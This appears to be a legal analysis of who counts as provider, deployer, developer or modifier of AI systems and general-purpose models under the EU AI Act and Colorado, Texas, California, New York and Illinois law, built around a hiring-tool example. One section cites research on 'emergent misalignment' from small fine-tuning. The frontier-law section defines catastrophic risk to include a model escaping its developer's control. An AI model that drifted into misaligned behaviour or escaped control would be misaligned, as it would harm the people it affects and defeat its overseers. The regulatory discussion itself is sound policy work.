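One sentence in the terms of use forbidding high-risk uses might be enough to free a supplier of general-purpose software from having to help customers who ignore it. An employer that uses the software to rank job applicants anyway would have all the duties of a provider and no right to the supplier's help. There is a reasonable case for this, since the employer broke the terms and a company with millions of customers cannot support every forbidden use. But it does not help the applicants, because the person assessing the tool cannot see how it works. Schnurr asks the Commission to clarify where such a restriction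 must appear and whether the supplier must back it with technical safeguards.

The exception is also badly drafted. Where it applies, "this paragraph shall not apply", but the same paragraph also releases the first provider from its role. If the exception is read literally, a supplier that forbade high-risk use would remain the provider of the altered system, and so be worse off than one that allowed it. A court would probably limit the exception to cooperation and documents, because its closing words refer only to those.

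All of this depends on the two companies knowing about each other. Schnurr points out that the Act does not appear to require the company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. It is also unclear whether the original provider must monitor its customers for modifications. An employer could become a provider without its supplier noticing, or without realizing it.

### Written agreements with suppliers

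Article 25(4), which requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk AI system and its suppliers, applies even if nobody changes role. It covers much more than models, including model training, retraining, testing and software integration, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*. In 2026, legislators added "AI model" to the article's own list of supplies.

The author of a free program that extracts text from CVs has no obligations to the Vendor, because open-source tools and components are exempt. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, so the Lab and the Tuner cannot rely on it.

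It is hard to see how they would comply, since they cannot sign agreements with companies they have never heard of. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a companion to the first study, finds the same problem in ordinary commercial chains. For example, a hiring tool may run on one company's chat system, which uses another company's model. The tool's maker has a contract with the first company but not with the second. An AI agent makes this harder because it may call an outside web service that its developers did not choose in advance and whose owner does not know that the agent is screening job applicants.

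The article refers only to agreements between the high-risk provider and its suppliers, which suggests a separate contract with each. Schnurr prefers a chain, in which each company gets information from its direct supplier and passes it on. This would need far fewer contracts and use existing relationships. However, the article does not require a supplier to collect information from companies further up the chain, so the arrangement would depend on each company's contracts unless the Commission issued guidance.

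Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the high-risk provider about that system. A supplier could exclude high-risk use in its terms, but the duty would still apply if it knew of such use and had accepted it. The aim is to keep the rules for high-risk systems from applying to every digital service that such a system uses.

This would make the duty possible to perform. But a company that only publishes model weights has no such contract with anyone, so the Lab and the Tuner would owe the Vendor nothing under Article 25(4). The rule on open general-purpose models would then lose most of its effect. Legislators deliberately kept those models out of the open-source exemption, and in 2026 they made explicit that the article covers models.

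Even a supplier covered by the rule has to give the provider only the information it needs for one of its duties under the Act. Schnurr suggests that a provider should be able to ask for more about the components that most affect the system's risks. The Tuner's data would be one of these, because it shapes how the model scores applicants.

The paper proposes different channels for different kinds of information:

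- Suppliers would publish general facts, such as a component's purpose and main functions.
- They would share test results privately, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.
- They would show the most sensitive material, such as security weaknesses, to a regulator or a trusted third party.

The third channel has no clear basis in Article 25(4), which says suppliers must give the information to the high-risk provider. Schnurr thinks that contracts could allow for a trusted third party, but that sending the information to a regulator instead would need official guidance.

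The new fines may not cover every supplier, because they apply to the obligations of "providers and operators" under Article 25(2) and (4). A firm that only sells training data or runs tests is neither a provider nor one of the other five kinds of operator, so on this wording it could refuse to sign an agreement without risking the fine. The Vendor could be fined for the missing agreement, and its remedy would be to switch suppliers.

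### When a modification is substantial

Whether a customer becomes a provider often depends on whether it has made a "substantial modification" to the system. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan for in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

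Schnurr applies the definition of substantial modification to a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then starts using the tool to assess existing employees for promotion, gives it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the vendor's assessment did not cover them, and the retailer would then become the provider.

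Smaller changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the unchanged tool for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level jobs.
- It retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts accuracy between demographic groups.
- It alters the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provided.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy.

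Whether a customer that adjusts the cut-off becomes a provider may depend on what the vendor's assessment covers. A vendor that expects such adjustments can assess a range of settings in advance, and changes within that range would not make the customer a provider. A vendor that assesses only the factory settings saves work but exposes its customers to more risk. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice for providers. A buyer may not know which choice the vendor made unless it asks which changes the assessment covers.

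Another weakness is that a permitted change to one AI system can make a connected system work less well without requiring anyone to reassess them together. In a hospital example, the first of four connected systems estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and others use its score to advise on anaesthesia and to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The supplier of the first system recalibrates it on newer data, as its assessment allowed, and its predictions for elderly patients improve. The ward alarm now receives scores unlike those its supplier tested, and may work less well even though nobody has changed it. None of the systems has undergone a substantial modification, so no one has to reassess the combination. The suppliers' monitoring duties still apply, but each supplier sees mainly its own system.

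General-purpose systems raise a further problem because they have no initial conformity assessment to compare a change with. Suppose a company gives all its staff a chat assistant. Personnel staff use it to summarise CVs, and some begin asking it to compare candidates. At some point the company may have changed the assistant's intended purpose without any manager deciding to. Schnurr warns that a low threshold for such a change would turn many ordinary deployers into providers. A high threshold is also a problem, because a chatbot's comparison can influence a hiring decision as much as a score from a specialised tool.

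The study makes six recommendations, all for guidance from the Commission's AI Office:

1. Give criteria and examples of the changes that affect compliance.
2. Explain how far an intended purpose can expand before the change is substantial.
3. Explain how the rules apply to general-purpose and agentic systems.
4. Draw a line between testing, internal use and placing on the market.
5. Specify what the companies in a chain must tell each other.
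6. Align terms with those in other EU product laws.

The study argues that routine updates should normally fall outside the definition, so that companies are not afraid to improve their systems. Because many small updates could then add up to a very different system, it suggests a periodic review of their combined effect as a possible safeguard. The review would matter most for hiring tools and other products that suppliers update frequently.

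CERRE discloses that the project received support or input from several of its members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Schnurr is responsible for the conclusions, and the examples can be judged on their merits. But companies that supply software to many others would benefit from narrow cooperation duties and a high threshold for modification, so a regulator should also hear from the employers and hospitals that use these systems.

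### The Commission's guidelines

The Commission has yet to answer many of these questions. It must issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*, and the 2026 amendments added Article 26 to the list. The Commission's plan, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, lists separate documents on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* reported that the AI Office was due to work on the guidelines during 2026. The Office was still developing those two documents when Schnurr's studies came out in June.

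The Commission is further along with its guidelines on which systems are high-risk. It published a draft on 19 May 2026, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, and companies had until 23 July to comment. The draft affects roles indirectly, because a customer who changes a system's purpose becomes a provider under the third event only if the new purpose is high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption for minor or preparatory tasks could be narrower than many providers expect. If so, more customers who adapt general-purpose systems will become providers.

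### When the duties begin

Articles 16, 25 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 for recruitment and the other Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market are exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully supplied even one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The Vendor could therefore keep selling its current hiring tool after December 2027 without meeting them. The exemption covers all operators of the system, so the Employer's duties as a deployer would be suspended too. The exemption has an end date only for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

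Recital 177 treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. The missing guidelines on substantial modification will therefore also help determine how long old systems remain exempt from the rules. A vendor that replaces its underlying model every few months may find it hard to argue that the design is unchanged.

### Who supervises whom

The Act divides supervision between the AI Office in Brussels and national market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale in each member state. The 2026 amendments give the AI Office sole responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one developed by another company in the same corporate group. They also give it sole responsibility for systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

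National authorities still supervise some systems in the first group, namely AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure, and certain systems in law enforcement, border control, finance and the courts. They also supervise systems whose developer uses an unrelated company's model, such as the Vendor's. The Vendor therefore answers to a national authority, although the Commission supervises the Lab's model.

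The AI Office's sole responsibility covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. Suppose the Employer replaced the Vendor's product with a hiring tool that a large AI company had built on its own model. The AI Office would supervise the AI company, while an Irish authority would supervise the Employer's use of the tool. An applicant might be wrongly rejected because of a flaw in the tool, careless use or both, but neither authority could take action against both companies.

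The amendments provide some links between national authorities and the AI Office. If a national authority has good reason to suspect a company that the AI Office supervises, it can send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office has four months to decide whether to act. Providers under the Office's supervision report serious incidents to it, and it must promptly inform the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. For a foreign company with a representative in Luxembourg, that is the Luxembourg authority, even if the incident happened in Ireland.

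## General-purpose model providers and those who modify their models

The roles of provider and deployer of a high-risk system relate to a product with a particular use. The EU AI Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models inside such products, and the only role in those rules is the model's provider. According to the European Commission's service desk FAQ, an employer that buys licences for its staff to use a model already on the EU market is not the model's provider and doesn't have to check that the model complies.

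A model becomes a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the boundary between the two is unclear in products with many components, which makes it unclear who has a provider's duties. The hiring example is simpler because the Lab and the Tuner supply models, while the Vendor supplies a system.

Under the Act, a "downstream provider" is a company like the Vendor that provides a system containing a model. It has none of the duties of a model provider. The Commission uses "downstream modifier" for a company like the Tuner that alters someone else's model.

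### Which models count, and who provides them

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much computing power to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. The threshold is only an indicator, so a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 operations, while a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it has wide abilities.

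Under the Act, a model has systemic risk if its advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but not by arguing that its safeguards have made the model safe. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

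As with systems, the provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. If a developer uploads a model to someone else's repository, the developer is still the provider, so the Lab cannot pass its duties to the Host. When several organisations build a model for a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, but it may be the consortium itself. A coordinator that is the provider would need its partners' training records before release, because it has to document their work.

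### Duties under Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to:

- keep technical documentation for the AI Office and, through it, for national authorities
- give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their AI systems
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Some open-source providers are exempt from the first two, but not those whose models, like the Lab's, have systemic risk.

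According to the European Commission's general FAQ, the documentation for downstream providers covers the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, the technical requirements for integrating it, and the type and origin of its data. The Lab must give this documentation to "providers of AI systems". The Tuner is not one, because it passes on a model rather than a system. The Vendor is one, but it builds on the Tuner's version of the model. Even if the Vendor obtains the Lab's documentation, it will learn only what the model was like before the Tuner changed it.

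Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties would do little for the Applicant, because one employer's biased shortlist is hardly a systemic risk, although the same bias in thousands of products might be.

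The duties last throughout a model's life, and the Commission counts everything that one provider develops from the same large initial training run as a single model. This affects deadlines, because models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A version released today under a new name may get the later deadline if its provider developed it from the same training run as one of those models.

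Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can also evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Office has also opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, which the Vendor could use if the Lab withheld documentation.

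### The one-third test

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, they become one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is that the modification used more than one-third of the original model's compute.

A modifier that cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it uses one-third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. The table shows how each threshold applies to the Tuner's run of 10^22 operations.

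| Situation | Threshold | Shortfall of the Tuner's run |
|---|---|---|
| The Tuner knows that the Lab used 4×10^25 | 1.3×10^25 | About 1,300 times too small |
| The Tuner cannot know or estimate the Lab's figure | 3.3×10^24 | About 330 times too small |
| As above, but the original model has no systemic risk | 3.3×10^22 | About 3 times too small |

The fallback can change the outcome for larger modifiers. A company that spent 5×10^24 operations altering the Lab's model would reach the threshold only if it didn't know the Lab's compute figure. Modifiers therefore have a reason to ask for that figure, and a lab that publishes it may spare some of them a provider's duties.

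The Commission's guidelines call the one-third threshold "indicative", so a smaller modification could in principle make someone a provider. But the Commission's general FAQ says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than one-third. The Tuner can probably rely on the FAQ's version in practice, although a court would not have to accept it. In April 2026 the Commission's service desk FAQ still gave the same test and fallback figures.

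A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own modification, and its copyright policy and summary of training content have to cover only the data it added. The guidelines do not limit the Article 55 duties for systemic-risk models in this way. They presume that a modified version of such a model also has systemic risk, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet those duties. Recital 109 of the Act limits a modifier's obligations to the modification, which could support a narrower reading, but it is hard to test only the changed part of a model for dangerous abilities.

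### Why the Commission set a high threshold

The European Commission wanted a rule that companies could check easily. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so a modifier can estimate it without testing the model. The Commission set the threshold as a fraction of the compute used to train the original model. A fixed threshold would have been stricter on people who modify large models, because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute.

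The Commission expects modifications above the one-third threshold to usually involve a lot of new data, which justifies new copyright and transparency duties. It also thinks the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would affect systemic risk. The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describe it as "primarily forward-looking". The general FAQ also gives an economic reason for the threshold, which is that most developers can build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden.

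### Compute as a measure of changed risk

The main objection is that a small amount of training can greatly change a model's behaviour. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, cite research on "emergent misalignment", in which even minimal further training changes a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly. A company can also alter a model's output without using any training compute, by giving it standing instructions or connecting it to a collection of documents.

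Hacker and Holweg's clearest example is an organisation that takes a model with systemic risk and trains it on hate speech. If only original providers had duties, nobody would have to assess the new risk, because the original provider did not do the training and a chatbot is not a high-risk system. They argue from this that the Act must cover some modifiers. The one-third test does cover some, but it leaves the same gap if the hate-speech training is too small to meet the test, as it probably would be.

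One reply is that the original provider should anticipate small modifications. The Commission's reasoning suggests this, since it excuses the original provider only from foreseeing large ones. But in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) knew of no way to calculate in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, and doubted that one would appear soon. The Lab can test some likely modifications, but it could not fulfil a duty to anticipate them all.

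Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold and add a short, structured review of what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if it exceeded the threshold or if the review found a major risk. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would normally pass the review, while connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency would not. The Tuner could become a provider if it had trained the model on biased hiring records. A weakness of this test is that the Tuner would carry out the review itself and would escape a provider's duties by finding nothing serious.

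A regulator could instead measure the change in behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways of doing so:

- **Capabilities.** Score both models in four cognitive domains and add up the absolute differences between the scores. Successive changes in the same direction add up, so a modifier could not hide a large change by making it in small steps.
- **Individual answers.** Give both models the same multiple-choice questions and calculate (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance). A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than between two independent models.

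The study prefers the first method because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth. But it recognises that a model's tendencies, and hence its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same. A model that had learned to mark down older applicants might score almost the same as before. The second method could detect the difference, but only if it included suitable questions. The study sets no threshold for either method and considers that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a new one. This supports the Commission's decision to use a simple rule, but not the particular fraction it chose.

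### Changes below the threshold

When a modification is too small to make the modifier a new provider, someone must still keep the model's documentation accurate. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) finds no express rule on who must do this. It reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible, even for others' changes. But the Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider anything.

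Orrick recommends contracts that make modifiers report their changes, allow audits and cover any resulting fines. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses the stronger option of requiring the original developer to restrict modifications, for example by blocking fine-tuning above a certain amount of compute. Both approaches suit a company that keeps its model on its own servers and lets customers fine-tune it there. The Lab has published its weights, so it cannot block the Tuner's changes or expect the Tuner to report them.

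Renaming a modified model may also change who counts as its provider. Orrick suggests that a company which markets a modified model under its own name becomes its provider, however small the change. Hacker and Holweg reach a similar result by analogy with the rule on rebranding high-risk systems, although they think an invented name such as "UnicornGPT" would avoid this result. The guidelines' section on modifiers contains no such rule, so whether the Tuner counts as a provider could depend on an argument that no court has tested.

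Another gap arises when several companies modify a model, or when one company does so in several steps. The guidelines do not specify whether a modifier must add its successive changes together, and Orrick advises companies to keep a running total. Hacker and Holweg explain that the April 2025 draft contained a further test for systemic risk. A modifier would also have become a provider if its compute, added to that used for the original model, exceeded 10^25 floating-point operations. The final guidelines omit this test.

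Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10^24 operations and another fine-tunes it with 2×10^24. The total of 1.1×10^25 exceeds the 10^25 threshold, but the second company does not become a provider under the one-third test because its fine-tuning used only 22% as much compute as the original training. If the first company had done the fine-tuning itself, the total would have counted. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise concludes that fine-tuning probably counts towards the threshold. Two companies could therefore produce a model that nobody has to assess under Article 55, although either would have had to assess it if it had done all the work alone. The Commission could still argue that the fine-tuning significantly changed the model's systemic risk, since the one-third test is only an indicator.

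### When a model's maker excludes the EU

If a company builds another developer's model into a system and sells that system in the EU, the European Commission's guidelines treat the model as being on the EU market. The developer is then the model's provider under the Act, even if it is outside the EU, unless it has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If it has, the company that built the system becomes the model's provider.

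Suppose the Lab had released its model only outside the EU, under terms that ruled out any use there, and the Vendor built its hiring tool on the model anyway. The Vendor would have to meet the duties in Articles 53 and 55 for a model trained with 4×10^25 operations. The guidelines let a company that modifies a model document only its own changes, but they don't extend this limit to a company in the Vendor's position. The Vendor would have to describe a training process it never saw and summarise data it never held. If the Lab had not disclosed how much compute it used, the Vendor might not know that Article 55 applied.

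The guidelines also leave open what happens when the Vendor gets the model from a modifier instead of directly from the Lab. If the Tuner passed on the model without the Lab's restriction, the Vendor could unknowingly become the model's provider. The guidelines don't specify whether a licence clause is enough to exclude the EU or whether the developer must also block downloads from there.

The Commission aims to ensure that every general-purpose model in use in the EU complies with the Act. A developer that has stayed out of the EU market can fairly argue that it isn't responsible for compliance there, whereas the Vendor chose the model and profits from it. But the rule gives the Vendor no right to the Lab's records. Unless the Lab agrees to share them, the Vendor's only practical way to comply is to build on a different model.

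## Developers and deployers in US state laws

The EU AI Act covers both hiring tools and the models inside them. US states regulate the two under separate laws that have little connection to each other. Colorado, Texas and California have rules for companies that use AI to make decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Laws in California, New York and Illinois cover "frontier developers", the few companies that train the largest models.

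Colorado's AI law and California's frontier AI law define "developer" differently. In Colorado, a ten-person software firm that has never trained a large model can be a developer. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a large enough model, even if it never sells anything.

### Colorado's first AI act and its replacement

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, enacted in 2024, required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", including unintended differences in how a system treated different groups. Employers would have had to set up risk management programmes, carry out impact assessments and annual reviews, and make disclosures, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*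 (2026).

The legislature replaced the act with a bill that senators introduced on 1 May 2026 and the governor signed on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 26-189*, 2026). It drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments, and instead requires developers to inform deployers and deployers to inform the people affected.

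Neither the developer nor the deployer has to test a tool for bias or otherwise look for discrimination beforehand, though an employer that discriminates still breaks Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law. Legislators must have known they were removing the duty to look, since the 2024 act was built around it.

The 2024 act was due to apply from 30 June 2026, and SB 26-189 does not replace it until 1 January 2027, so on paper the old duties apply for six months. AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) mentions that a federal court paused enforcement of the 2024 act. If the pause has lasted, no company will have had to answer for those duties.

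### Who counts as a Colorado developer or deployer

SB 26-189 applies to "covered" automated decision-making technology, which processes personal data and produces output that "materially influences" a decision about someone's access to a job, education, housing, a loan, insurance, health care or public benefits. To meet that test, the output must affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor. A tool whose ranking determines which applicants a recruiter interviews would be covered, but one that only summarises CVs for a human reader would not. General chatbots are outside the act if nobody markets or sets them up for such decisions and their terms of use forbid that use.

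Colorado's act defines a deployer as anyone doing business in the state who "deploys" covered technology. It doesn't define "deploys", but the deployer's duties make sense only if the word means using the technology to make decisions, as it does in the EU.

A Colorado developer is anyone doing business in the state who does one of the following:

1. develops covered technology or makes it commercially available, for example by selling or licensing it
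2. develops a component that is meant or marketed to be part of covered technology
3. deliberately modifies other technology and changes its use, so that it becomes covered.

Resellers fit the first description, just as they fit the ISO definition of a provider. But the developer's main duty is to supply documents about technology "developed by the developer". A reseller could accept that it counts as a developer but argue that it owes no documents because it developed nothing. A component maker has a similar argument, since it developed only part of the covered tool.

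The act also has no equivalent of the EU rule requiring component suppliers to sign agreements with the provider of the finished system. The Vendor in the hiring example must describe the categories of training data only "to the extent known", and the act gives it no right to learn more from the companies that supplied its model.

### How a tool can end up without a developer

Several kinds of company do not count as developers under the act. One is a company that builds a tool and uses it only internally, although it is still a deployer and must notify the people it makes decisions about. Exempting it from a developer's duty to provide documents makes sense, because it has no customer to give them to.

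A component maker is excluded if someone builds its component into covered technology without the maker's "actual knowledge". The test protects even a maker who should have guessed, so it gives companies a reason not to ask customers what they are building. But under a stricter test, the makers of widely used software would have to monitor thousands of customers.

The act also removes the developer role from a product's original developer, or "preceding developer", if an unaffiliated company modifies the product in a way that changes its intended or marketed use. Unlike the EU Act, Colorado's act does not require the original developer to help the company that made the change.

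Two of these exclusions can apply to the same tool. The retailer in the earlier example, which adapts a tool for screening applicants for shop jobs to assess staff for promotion, probably becomes the tool's provider under the EU Act. In Colorado, the seller no longer counts as the developer because the intended use has changed. The retailer is not a developer either, because it developed the new version only for its own use. It would be the deployer of a tool with no developer, and nobody would have to provide any documentation about it.

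A court could avoid this result by limiting the internal-use exclusion to tools that a company builds from scratch. Colorado's attorney general can also adopt rules to clarify the act. The act's text does not settle the question, perhaps because the bill was signed just two weeks after it was introduced.

### What a developer must tell deployers

From January 2027, a Colorado developer must give each deployer:

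- a general statement of the tool's intended uses and known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them
- its known limitations and risks
- instructions for using and monitoring it and for human review of its output
- whatever else the deployer reasonably needs in order to write its notices to consumers.

The developer may withhold trade secrets but must tell the deployer that it has done so. It must also give notice of material updates within a reasonable time and keep records for three years. These duties apply only to uses for which the developer marketed, configured, licensed or otherwise supplied the tool.

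The word "known" in this list means that a developer must disclose a difference between the scores of older and younger applicants if it has found one, but has nothing to disclose if it never compared them. The 2024 act would have given companies a reason to check, because a company that didn't look for foreseeable discrimination would have had trouble showing reasonable care.

### What a deployer must tell the person affected

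A deployer must tell people that it uses covered technology, which it can do with a prominent public notice. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in it. It must also explain how to request more information, including the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used.

The deployer owes those further details only "to the extent the deployer receives the necessary information from the developer". This spares deployers a duty they could not perform, but it can leave the rejected applicant without the details. If the developer withheld the information unlawfully, the attorney general can act against the developer. If the developer lawfully withheld a trade secret, nobody owes the applicant the missing details. The act also does not require a deployer to pursue a developer who sends nothing.

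The same wording is a problem for in-house tools. The act recognises no "developer" for these tools, so a company that uses its own has received nothing from one. Read literally, the clause might excuse that company, even though it built the tool and is the deployer best able to explain its decisions. The attorney general's rules on these notices, due by 1 January 2027, could close this loophole.

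A person who has been turned down can also ask to have incorrect data corrected and to have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must not simply defer to the tool and must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind its output. However, the list of documents that developers must provide doesn't mention principal factors. Its last item covers what deployers need for their notices, but human review comes under a different section of the act. A thorough developer might cover the factors in its instructions for human review. If it doesn't, the deployer must either arrange a review without the necessary information or argue that a review is not commercially reasonable.

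### Who enforces the act and who pays

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a fixable violation before taking enforcement action. For the first budget year, the legislature set aside $46,190 and assumed the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little staff time, the state will probably rely more on complaints than on inspections.

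Rejected applicants cannot sue under SB 26-189, but they can sue under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws. The act changes how courts divide responsibility in those cases. Developers and deployers can both be liable, and the court allocates fault between them according to how much each contributed to the violation.

Suppose a court awards an applicant $100,000 and finds the Vendor 70% at fault and the Employer 30%. The Vendor owes $70,000 and the Employer $30,000. The act does not create joint and several liability, under which the applicant could collect the whole sum from either company. If the Vendor has gone bankrupt, the applicant would recover only the Employer's $30,000, unless existing law already allows the applicant to collect the whole sum from the Employer.

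A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the tool in a way the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". Any one of these is enough, so a developer that advertises a tool for hiring could not avoid liability by forbidding that use in its licence. But if a landlord buys a tool made for sorting job applications and uses it to reject tenants, only the landlord is liable. This is fair to a developer that had no reason to expect the use. It is harder to defend when the developer knows that many customers use its product this way and does nothing to stop them, since the limit on liability still applies.

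The act voids any contract clause that makes a developer or deployer pay for the other's part in unlawful discrimination. Without this rule, a large vendor could require every customer to cover the vendor's share of any damages, and a small employer would have little choice but to sign. The ban does not apply to uses the developer did not intend, if the developer supplied the required documents. Developers and deployers may still buy insurance.

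The act partly exempts some industries. Insurers that follow Colorado's separate rules on algorithms are treated as complying with the act in their insurance business, and most of the act does not apply to health-care organisations covered by federal privacy law. Both still have to comply with the act when they use AI to hire people.

### Decision rules in Texas and California

Texas uses the same two roles for a narrower purpose. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, defines a developer as anyone who develops an AI system provided in the state, even for free, and a deployer as anyone who deploys one for use there. Neither may develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a difference in results between groups is not enough to prove that intent.

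Whether a company is a developer or a deployer therefore matters less in Texas than in Colorado, because both roles carry the same prohibition and a developer has no general duty to document a hiring tool for the employer. If a vendor's product marks down older applicants by accident, neither the vendor nor its customer has broken this part of the Texas act. Companies that follow NIST's risk management framework can use that as part of a defence.

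California's rules rely mostly on roles that existed before AI. Under its employment regulations, in force since October 2025, a vendor that screens applicants on an employer's behalf can count as the employer's "agent" and share responsibility for discrimination. "Agent" fits such a vendor better than "developer" because the vendor scores applicants every day as well as selling software.

California's privacy regulations place duties on a "business" that uses automated technology for significant decisions. From January 2027, it must give people notice and, with exceptions, let them opt out. A business that supplies the technology to another must pass on the facts that the recipient needs for its own risk assessment. This gives a company using a tool a clearer claim to information from its supplier than Texas law does, but only if both companies are large enough, or handle enough personal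 data, for California's privacy law to cover them.

### Frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois

The frontier laws define their main role by computing power. California's act, available as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), came first. New York followed with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Legislators rewrote it in March 2026 to match California's text more closely, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. Illinois adopted nearly the same definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed on 6 July 2026.

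In all three states, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so a developer can have the heaviest EU duties for a model that these state laws don't cover. Whoever trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

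The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The amendment replaced this threshold with the revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The revenue test is easier to check from company accounts, but revenue is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is. A new lab with billions of dollars from investors and few customers can train a frontier model without becoming a large frontier developer.

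### What frontier developers must do

Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers. They have to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

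Large frontier developers must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The laws differ mainly in timing and enforcement.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
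| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Registration with the state | Not required | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The framework must cover ten subjects, including security, outside evaluation and internal use, but none of the laws defines how much risk is too much. Each company sets its own limits and must keep to them. ISO/IEC 42001 takes a similar approach, but under these laws a company that breaks its own rules can face a penalty.

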